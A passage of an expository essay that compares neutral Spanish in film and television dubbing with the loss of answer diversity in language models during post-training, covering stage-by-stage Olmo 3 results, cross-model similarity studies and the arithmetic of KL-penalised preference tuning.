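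López González sorts the vocabulary by Gutiérrez Maté's scheme. Some words are general in the Americas, such as *manejar* for "drive". Others are Mexican, such as *platicar* for "chat" and *popote* for a drinking straw. A third group replaces local words, such as *niñera* for *canguro* ("kangaroo"), Spain's word for a babysitter. Some replacements avoid vulgar meanings. *Insecto* replaces *bicho* ("bug"), which means "penis" in Puerto Rico, and *tomar* replaces *coger*, Spain's everyday verb for "take", which is a crude word for sex in much of the Americas. The *Élite* dubbers still left one *coger* in a line about picking up cutlery.

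Dubbers also catch differences that dictionaries miss. *Apetecer* ("to feel like") has no regional label and Latin Americans understand it, but the *Élite* dubbers replaced it. The Academy's corpus supports that choice, since the word occurs there 31.8 times per million words in texts from Spain and 3.4 times in texts from the Americas, according to the *Élite* study.

The *Élite* dubbers are less reliable at judging small words. The study compares their choices with those of another team, which redubbed the Mexican film *Inspiración* (2001) for Spain. That team added *vale* ("OK") and the interjection *buah* to make the characters sound Spanish, and the *Élite* dubbers removed both from *Élite*. But the teams disagreed about *pues*. The *Élite* dubbers removed it almost everywhere, while the other team found it already in the Mexican script and kept it.

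Diminutives disappear too. Llorente Pinto found practically none in *Terranostra*, in any social setting, although much of Latin America uses them constantly and other telenovelas are full of them. Perhaps they are left out because they sound too intimate for a neutral script, or because their endings vary by country.

In writing, a translator can alternate between regional words instead of choosing one. The Spanish edition of Microsoft's encyclopedia *Encarta*, which Llorente Pinto looked at, sometimes uses *melocotón* for "peach" and sometimes *durazno*, and a reader soon learns both. An actor who alternated like this would sound odd, though *Terranostra* suggests that some do.

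Insults and exclamations lose the most because, as Gutiérrez Maté points out, they are among the parts of a language that vary most from place to place. Dubbers often can't find a suitable shared form and fall back on something bland. López González gives an example from *Friends*, where *Es un cabrón* ("He's a bastard") becomes *Es una mala persona* ("He's a bad person").

But dubbers don't always remove strong language. In *Élite*, *cojones* ("bollocks") becomes *carajo*, which is also vulgar, and *mierda* ("shit") stays. Netflix may allow stronger language in a teen drama than a network did in a comedy, but these choices also suggest that dubbers can find a shared swearword when a client will accept one.

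### What *Cloud Atlas* loses

The film *Cloud Atlas* interweaves six stories set between the nineteenth century and a distant future. It is based on a novel by David Mitchell, who uses language to define both periods and characters. This makes the film an unusually hard test, as Gutiérrez Maté acknowledges. But the studios in Mexico and Spain worked independently from the same English script, so comparing their versions can help separate what neutral Spanish loses from what any translation would lose.

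| English | Latin American dub | Dub made in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is our fucking money?" | *¿En dónde está nuestro dinero?* ("Where is our money?") | *¿Dónde está nuestra puta pasta?* ("Where's our fucking dough?") |
| "if I bailed when things got a little tough" | *si me asustara...* ("if I got scared...") | *si me rajase...* ("if I chickened out...") |
| "What sum we gonna moot?" | *¿Qué cantidad acordaremos?* ("What amount shall we agree on?") | *¿Qué suma podemos esbozar?* ("What sum might we sketch out?") |
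| "no fear, no harm" | *no tema, no lo lastimaré* ("don't be afraid, I won't hurt you") | *no temer, no daño* ("not fear, no harm") |

In the first line, the swearing makes a demand for money sound like a threat. The Latin American version sounds like a routine request for payment. The version from Spain is a little slangier than the English, since *pasta* is slang and "money" isn't, so it is an imperfect basis for comparison.

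Not every such line loses its force. "Felix fuckin' Finch" becomes *Félix infeliz Finch* ("poor wretched Felix Finch"), which replaces the obscenity with a pun. It also keeps the three *f* sounds, which the audience can see on the actor's lips in close-up. Gutiérrez Maté thinks Mexican dubbing actors probably vary their intonation more than Spanish ones do. If so, their delivery may restore some of the missing force.

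In this line, a daughter uses the informal word "bail" to explain why she won't give up. *Rajarse* is also informal and keeps the meaning of backing out. Its replacement, *asustarse*, suits any occasion and only means getting frightened, so the line loses its casual tone and some of its meaning. López González lists the same substitution and labels *rajarse* colloquial, not regional, so geography doesn't explain the change.

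Removing marked forms also affects elevated language. In the English dialogue, one character repeats "moot", used as an archaic verb, to make fun of another's pompous speech. The dub for Spain uses an equally affected phrase. In the Latin American dub, the characters talk about agreeing on an amount, so there is nothing pompous to mock.

The fourth line belongs to Autua, an enslaved man played by a Black actor. His English lacks articles and forms of "to be", and he says "you know I". The dub made in Spain gives him bare infinitives and *tú ver a mí* (roughly "you to see me"). In the Latin American dub he conjugates his verbs, uses the future tense, addresses the lawyer Ewing with a polite *usted*, and leaves out only one article. The audience no longer hears that he has only partly learned the language, or how much his speech differs from Ewing's.

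Gutiérrez Maté suggests that the dubbers may have had a good reason for this. Spanish literature has a long tradition of giving Black characters broken Spanish, mainly for comic effect. In Latin America, where many people descend from enslaved Africans, a dub that did the same could recall both that caricature and the history behind it. The Brazilian dub also gives Autua ordinary grammar, while the French, Italian and German dubs have him speak brokenly. On this view, neutralising his speech protects him from ridicule but removes some information about his situation.

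The evidence is suggestive but thin. France also had slave colonies, so a country's past doesn't neatly explain how the dubs differ, although the French version's audience is largely European. Mexican dubbers would probably have standardized Autua's speech anyway, since they did the same for other characters, including an undocumented Latina immigrant. The dub made in Spain marks her speech with Latin American usage, while the Latin American dub gives her no distinctive forms and keeps only her rapid, repetitive delivery. To separate the two motives, one would need to see how Mexican studios treat white characters who are learning a language.

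The people of the distant future speak an English that Mitchell partly invented. They say "kindsome", "sorrysome" and "true-true", which means the absolute truth. They also use features that exist today, such as "ain't" and sentences without a subject. The Spanish dub builds an equivalent from children's mistakes, rural speech and new compounds such as *mortifastidiar*, which joins the verbs for "mortify" and "annoy". *Gracias* becomes *gacias*. Some of the dialogue is in ordinary Spanish.

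The Latin American dub has only some changes in intonation and the words *pa* and *ma* for the parents. Viewers can still see from the costumes and ruins that civilisation has collapsed, but they can't hear that the language has changed with it, or that these people have lost the standard that writing once helped preserve.

The same dub uses a marked form on purpose in one scene. Some young men in a fast-food restaurant urge a friend to play a sexual prank on a waitress, shouting *¡Hazlo, hazlo!* ("Do it, do it!") with the *th* sound of Spain. Nothing in the original English explains the accent. The dubbers evidently used the Castilian consonant to make the men sound unpleasant. Neutral Spanish can therefore still mark a character when the marked form comes from outside its market.

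### Whose Spanish lies underneath?

Scholars disagree about which variety neutral Spanish is based on. According to Martínez Moreno, Lila Petrella found in 1997 that the educated norm of Madrid predominated in its vocabulary. He hears the accent of central Mexico in it, and Gutiérrez Maté and Crego García also place its base there. The two views are partly compatible because Petrella was writing about words and the others rely largely on sound. López González quotes her wider conclusion that neutral Spanish juxtaposes features from several norms rather than following a single one.

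The Academy's dictionary may explain how Madrid's words got in, since at least one of the dubbing professionals Ávila interviewed relied on it. It has long labelled words from the Americas by country but left most words peculiar to Spain unlabelled, as if everyone used them. The *Élite* study reports that the 1992 edition, which was current when Petrella wrote, marked only twelve entries as belonging to Spain. The 2014 edition marks just over 500. A Mexican dubber who checked the 1992 edition would have spotted the Argentine words but missed many of the Spanish ones. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would produce the mixture Petrella describes.

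### A practice without a definition

Ávila's interviewees could not define neutral Spanish. One reason may be that translators and dubbing professionals had little linguistic training and left decisions about loanwords and euphemisms to "common sense", as Montilla Martos concluded from a survey. The company guidelines that Gutiérrez Maté quotes set a goal but give no method for reaching it, and it is hard to aim for an accent that identifies no region if everyone in the studio comes from Mexico City.

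It is possible to write explicit rules for neutral Spanish. López González reports that the Miami news channel Telenoticias had a style book with pronunciation rules, a dictionary of taboo words and a list of 83 localisms with their neutral equivalents. But news covers a limited range of subjects and needs little slang, while a film can require anything from a lullaby to a bar fight.

Gutiérrez Maté thinks dubbers probably decide case by case, guided by perceptions they more or less share. He also cites Sabine Hofmann, who argues that people in the trade pass on their knowledge through work and training until it becomes a fairly stable practice. The evidence supports both views. Pronouns and consonants hardly vary from one dub to another, while the treatment of *pues* or *coger* seems to depend on who adapts the script. Dubbers can be consistent without a definition of neutral Spanish, but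 they are probably most consistent where the choices are few and easy to hear.

Llorente Pinto argues that neutral Spanish is easier to observe than the "standard Spanish" linguists have spent years trying to define, because anyone can record a dub and analyse it. This is a reply to the common objection that neutral Spanish isn't a real variety because nobody speaks it outside films and telenovelas. Gutiérrez Maté adds that both producers and audiences recognise neutral Spanish and know the principles behind it. His evidence is internet forums and the popularity of the name *español latino*, which returned 116 million Google results in December 2013.

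Search results show that people have a name for the variety, but not that they know its rules. One of his own examples suggests that some don't, since it is a Spanish internet meme that mocks Latin American dubs for saying *güey* ("dude"), a Mexican word he is sure the dubbers would avoid. Even so, the objection that nobody talks this way in conversation proves little, because the same is true of the language of insurance policies, which is still a recognisable register.

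Gutiérrez Maté himself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that neutral Spanish doesn't meet the linguist Eugenio Coseriu's definition of a variety. Coseriu defined a variety as a minimal self-sufficient system, one in which speakers can do everything they need to do. Neutral Spanish avoids insults, laments and exclamations, so two people who had only neutral Spanish would find it hard to quarrel. It can still carry a plot through three hours of film, and it isn't simply formal Spanish read aloud, because it is full of the features of conversation, such as short clauses and words that respond to another speaker.

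## How much variety do models lose in post-training, and at which stage?

Gutiérrez Maté compared two dubs of one script to see what neutral Spanish removes. Researchers can similarly compare copies of a language model from successive stages of training, but how much variety the model appears to lose depends on which differences between answers they measure.

### Four measures of diversity

Consider four possible answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time":

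1. Time is a river that carries us to the sea.
2. Hours flow past like water, and nobody swims back upstream.
3. Time is a thief.
4. Time is a tailor.

Answers 1 and 2 share no words, but both compare time to flowing water. Answers 3 and 4 differ by a single word but express quite different ideas. The first pair is therefore more diverse in wording but less diverse in ideas.

Karouzos and colleagues use four measures to distinguish such differences. For wording, they count the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers. Longer texts contain more distinct sequences, so they divide this count by the number expected in a text of the same length drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

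To compare meanings, a second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

A third measure uses a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another, which embeddings may not show. For example, "Take an umbrella" and "Leave the umbrella at home" contradict each other but may have similar embeddings because they share a topic. The classifier-based score is near 0 when all the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly contradict one another.

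The fourth measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. Researchers put the cosine similarities of *K* answers in a matrix, divide each entry by *K*, and compute the eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1.22 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 1.99. The score is easier to interpret than the semantic measure, but it isn't an independent check on it because both use the same embeddings.

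In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context that determines which differences matter. None of these four measures is designed to detect regional or formal language.

### Early studies blamed different stages

An early study linked the loss of variety to RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models handled inputs unlike their training data better than SFT models did, but gave less diverse answers. According to the literature review in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), however, RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

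In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect diversity in different ways, depending on whether diversity is measured in next-token predictions or finished answers. Other researchers blamed DPO for narrowing stories, or SFT for narrowing solutions to reasoning problems. These findings may all be correct, because the studies used different models, tasks and training data.

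### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues followed one family of models, Olmo 3, through all the stages. They tested 13 versions, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 15 tasks. The tasks included summarising news, writing code, solving mathematics problems, writing stories, and answering questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times with the same sampling settings.

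Two lines of the family, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in that order. The Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned in SFT from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The general-purpose Instruct line learned from a broader mixture. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

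| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about a third of the base model's diversity, but they lose it at different stages. On XSum, a news summarisation task, the base model scores 0.451. Think drops to 0.090 after SFT and 0.064 after DPO, while Instruct drops to 0.282 after SFT and 0.083 after DPO. This is probably because two teachers supplied nearly uniform examples for Think, which left little diversity for DPO to remove.

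The Instruct line began its SFT from the Think model, which had already lost 62 points during its own SFT, rather than from the base model. The 38-point loss in the table is therefore what remained after a second round of SFT, on broader data, restored 24 points. The broader data probably explains much of the recovery, although Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

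The RL-Zero result suggests that rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself narrow a model's answers much. The type of reward matters somewhat, since models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. But RL-Zero models are also much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems at the first attempt, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The same kind of training can narrow answers sharply when it starts from a tuned model. Reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity on the same mathematics problems by 37 points.

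Reasoning before answering could also have made Think's answers more alike. To test this, the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights. Most of their scores support this, but the summarisation scores don't. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, Think's semantic diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality fell badly on at least one summarisation task, so some of the recovered diversity may come from bad summaries.

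### More words, fewer kinds of story

In post-training, models mostly lose variety in meaning, and they can vary their wording while telling much the same story. When Think wrote stories from short prompts, it scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, up from the base model's 0.23, but its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's sixteen stories amounted to 6.9 distinct ones by the Vendi score, while Think's and Instruct's each amounted to about 2.6.

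Readers may still prefer the tuned model. A GPT model used as a judge chose the stories of Think and Instruct over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues point out that an automatic judge is a weak authority on fiction, but the margin for Think and Instruct is very large.

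Two details slightly weaken the contrast. The word measure pools all sixteen answers, so it penalises repetition within a story as well as between stories. If the base model tends to repeat itself within a story, part of the rise in word diversity comes from correcting that fault. The logical measure also stayed above 1 for both tuned models, which indicates that their stories still contradicted one another about what happens. The stories may have become more alike in theme and tone than in plot.

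### Removing errors and narrowing good answers

Losing diversity does no harm when the missing answers were wrong. For example, a base model might answer a sum with 12, 15 and 40, while the tuned model always gives the correct answer, 12. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones.

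On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted, so most of it was real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test, and under 10% on another, where nearly all the lost diversity had come from faulty programs.

Even real narrowing may be small in absolute terms. On the grade-school problems, the base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 distinct ones, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 after post-training. But the overall loss of variety affects anyone who samples a model several times and takes the most common answer. Doing so raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's sixteen answers were nearly the same.

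This separation is only possible where someone can mark an answer right or wrong. Nobody can mark a story that way, or most questions about values, and a single way of answering would matter most in those tasks. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, Think and Instruct each lost about 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. The measures don't distinguish between losing mistakes, rambling and points of view.

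### Similar answers from different companies

Assistants from different companies may also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a line of phone cases.

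These similarities look large beside Jiang and colleagues' baseline of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. From the original answers, they picked pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8.

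A smaller effect remains after this correction, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But an average similarity of 0.71 between two models may be no higher than the similarity between two different ideas about the same subject.

It is also unclear how diverse the answers ought to be. A river appeared in 90% of the metaphors for time in the original study, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but did not use the "human" answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

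*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't compare models before and after tuning, so it can't show that post-training made them alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote, but the companies don't disclose enough for anyone to check.

### Was the narrowness already in the base model?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn their default answers in pretraining, and that later training only reveals or magnifies them. They asked the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Its completions were varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the completions called time a river. With the same preface, the base version of Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85% of its completions.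 The models had no further training before the preface was added, so they already had a narrow way of answering, and a few words typical of an assistant were enough to bring it out. This fits Biber and Conrad's view that a register's features follow from its situation.

In a second experiment, they trained Llama on about 950 ordinary questions and answers plus 30 metaphors about other subjects. The model then most often compared time to a river, although no river appeared in those examples. Next, they added one metaphor per subject to the training data. When that metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the subject. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no apparent effect, and the model picked up the comparison only after the data included five to seven copies.

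Five subjects and a thousand training examples are weak evidence for a claim about systems trained on millions. Even if the conclusion is correct, post-training could still have a large effect. A base model with a narrow mode enters it only in certain contexts, whereas a tuned model may answer that way by default.

Fortier and colleagues also measured the average similarity of answers to the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* requests after each training stage. Besides Olmo 3, they used Tülu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1.

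| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT. This seems right for Olmo 3, but the smaller Tülu model's similarity score after SFT is 0.706, about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured, with the same embedding model, for answers that express different ideas. Its score rises clearly above that level only after DPO. If diversity is 1 minus similarity, DPO removed about a third of the diversity that remained after SFT in both Tülu models, and about a seventh in both Olmo models.

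### Diversity compared with human answers

A model that is less diverse than its base model isn't necessarily less diverse than people. To compare models with people directly, Skobelev and colleagues estimated how often two independent answers from a model would match, then divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as diverse as the people, and a ratio of 2 means it effectively chooses among half as many answers.

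Researchers tested four small chat models on questions from three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, the typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were more uniform than people's. The fourth started closest to the human level. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches, two models were more uniform than human programmers and two were more diverse.

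Further SFT on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they had started above or below it. After roughly 3,000 survey answers, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a model away from the human level. The model that had started nearest to it rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *C* be the probability that two independent answers match, *p* the distribution of human answers and *q* the model's. Then

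|*C*(*p*) − *C*(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p*‖*q*),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts human answers than the true distribution would. As a model gets better at imitating its examples, this limit tightens, and its diversity has to approach theirs. SFT has no built-in tendency to make a model uniform, but it will reproduce the uniformity of its examples. That supports the explanation that Think collapsed because it had only two teachers.

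Prose is harder to compare than survey answers or programs, and an overall score can miss ways that imitation goes wrong. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), researchers trained a model on teachers' comments on essays. The model then gave more kinds of feedback, but used a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary within each kind. It also exaggerated the teachers' habit of asking questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments compared with 27% of theirs. The Olmo stories changed in the opposite way, with more varied words but less varied content.

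### The share due to preference tuning

Olmo 3 Instruct lost 66 points of semantic diversity, 23 of them (about a third) during DPO. Olmo 3 Think lost only 4 points during DPO, and later training restored them. Preference tuning reduced diversity in both models, but most of the loss had happened before it.

That order of importance doesn't hold for every model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, in two sizes of Olmo 2, the previous generation. In the model with 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the model with 13 billion, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate comparison, the two main methods of preference tuning lowered it by almost the same amount, from 2.35 to 2.17 with DPO and to 2.19 with PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF. The choice between them may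 matter less than how much variety remains after SFT.

A model can also become one-sided without preference data. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominate the models' default answers, even on subjects absent from the training data. Because the researchers deliberately made the training data one-sided, the experiment shows that each method can narrow a model's answers, but not how much it does so in a commercial assistant.

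The best estimate is that preference tuning directly causes about a third of the loss of variety in the best-documented general assistant. In other open models, its share ranges from almost nothing to more than half. These figures may miss an indirect effect. Many of the examples that Olmo 3 Instruct imitated in SFT came from GPT models, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences. If that tuning had already made the GPT models' answers more alike, Instruct would have learned that similarity in SFT, and a stage-by-stage comparison would attribute the loss to SFT. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a preference-tuned model.

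## Why does optimising for preferences reduce variety?

Developers tune models on preferences to get better answers and have no obvious reason to want less variety. Some of the loss of variety follows from the training objective, through arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. The rest comes from the people who judge the answers and from the examples the model imitates before preference tuning.

### The objective and its solution

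In RLHF, training pushes the model towards the largest possible value of

E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Here *y* is an answer to a given prompt, and *r*(*y*) is its reward, the score the reward model gives it. π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model (usually the one SFT produced) gives that answer, and π(*y*) is the probability that the tuned model does. E[*r*(*y*)] is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀), is the sum of π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over all possible answers. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and it grows as the tuned model's probabilities diverge from the starting model's. β sets how much this divergence counts against the reward. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

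The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

The exponential function, exp, turns the reward into a multiplier. *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer therefore starts from its old probability and gains or loses according to its reward. Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with new evidence in the same way, which explains the title of an early paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. DPO has the same solution.

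Suppose a sentence needs a Spanish word for "car", and the starting model writes *auto* 40% of the time, *carro* 35% and *coche* 25%. If all three words receive the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels out when divided by *Z*, so the shares stay the same whatever β is. Now suppose the reward for *carro* is 0.1 higher than for the other two.

| | Start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
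|---|---|---|---|---|
| *auto* | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |
| *carro* | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| *coche* | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |

At β = 0.05, the extra multiplier for *carro* is exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. Multiplying its original probability of 0.35 by 7.4 gives 2.59, while the other two words together stay at 0.65. *Carro* therefore has 2.59 out of a total of 3.24, or 80%. At β = 0.02, the multiplier is about 148.

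The penalty keeps the model using the other words. If the reward is 0.1 for *carro* and 0 for the others, and β stays at 0.05, a model that never changed would score 0.035. One that always wrote *carro* would get the full 0.1 but lose 0.052 to the penalty, for a total of 0.048. The model that writes *carro* 80% of the time scores 0.059, more than either.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so whether a β of 0.05 is strong or weak depends on the scale of the rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, the same reward lead of 0.1 would multiply the odds in favour of *carro* by more than 10⁴³.

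### How a small majority becomes a large one

Raters choose between answers, so developers have to convert the choices into rewards. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two rewards determines the share *p* of raters who prefer the first answer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Solving this for the reward gap gives log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If 60% of annotators prefer *carro* to *coche*, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(log 1.5/0.1), which equals 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model used the two words equally often, the tuned model would write *carro* 98% of the time and *coche* 2%.

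Slocum and colleagues prove the general rule. With two possible answers, the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to π₀(*y*) · *p*^(1/β), where *p* is now the share of raters who prefer that answer. A β of 0.1 raises that share to the tenth power, and a β of 0.01 raises it to the hundredth. In their example, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Even a 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

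They apply the result to synonyms too, and argue that when raters have no strong preference between two words, a model would settle on one of them. If raters are exactly indifferent, however, the formula leaves each word's share unchanged. But even a slight preference changes the shares, and a finite sample of judgements will nearly always contain one.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their argument assumes a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly, so better judgements would not solve the problem. If people split 51/49 between two answers and there is no penalty for departing from the starting model, the tuned model always gives the majority's answer. It reproduces that split only when β, the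 weight of the penalty, is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equal chances.

The second condition matters as much as the first. Suppose β is 1, the starting model uses a word 10% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer that word to the alternative. The tuned model will use it only 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model often favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra token makes an answer less probable. That weakens the finding as evidence about opinions, because a model can still express a viewpoint in many different wordings even if each one is improbable.

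Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, although removing the penalty would reduce diversity further. One part of the penalty rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and the other rewards it for staying with answers that were likely under the starting model. A single coefficient, β, controls both parts, so a developer who lowers it to let the model improve also lowers the incentive to vary.

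Amplifying a majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in the dataset they used, and note that much of it may be random error. If 60% of raters spot a mistake and 40% miss it, a model that follows the majority 98% of the time is better than one that repeats the mistake in 40% of its answers. But amplifying the majority does harm when both answers have merit. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one method and 40% use another, when only the second method works. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try the second method at least once in sixteen attempts, while a model with a 98/2 split would have about a one in four chance of doing so.

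### A narrow target, and a drift on the way to it

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity collapse results from successful training. They show that training with a KL penalty moves the model towards a target, the distribution given by the formula. If that target has one tall peak, more computing power and better optimisation only bring the model closer to it. Two common situations produce such a peak. In one, rewards differ and β is small, as with *carro*. In the other, several answers earn the same reward but the starting model strongly favours one of them, and training never corrects the imbalance. Using a different form of KL penalty doesn't change this conclusion.

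*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a section on how a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof rules out only total collapse. The proof correctly shows, using the same formula, that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the ideal tuned model, because a positive number times an exponential is never zero. An answer can still become so unlikely, at one chance in 10⁴³ for example, that no user will ever see it.

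Equal rewards should preserve the starting shares, but in practice they may not. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. They repeated the training with several values of β, and in all but one of the standard runs the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting model was extremely lopsided, the formula alone doesn't explain this.

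Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They study an idealised learner that maximises expected reward with no penalty. For two answers with current probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the logarithm of *p*₁/*p*₂ changes at the rate

*p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂,

where *a* is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the model's current average. Suppose half of a model's answers are useless and earn 0, while *auto*, *carro* and *coche* earn 1 and account for 20%, 17.5% and 12.5% of the answers. Each word has an advantage of 0.5. The update for *auto* is 0.10 and the update for *coche* is 0.0625, simply because the model tries *auto* more often. *Auto* pulls ahead although it is no better.

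The claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong for a practical training run. By the paper's own equation, the model's probabilities don't change if every answer earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. The drift also slows as the useless answers disappear, and a KL penalty counteracts it. But the drift did occur in an experiment on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, where a standard reinforcement learning algorithm put most of its probability on one region.

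Ordinary preference training does not necessarily reach its narrow target. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on real users' requests, using a reward model to score its answers. With a standard algorithm, semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the diversity of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The count of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. Developers stop training long before the optimum, so the formula describes where training leads but gives little indication of how far a particular model has gone.

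### A liking for typical text

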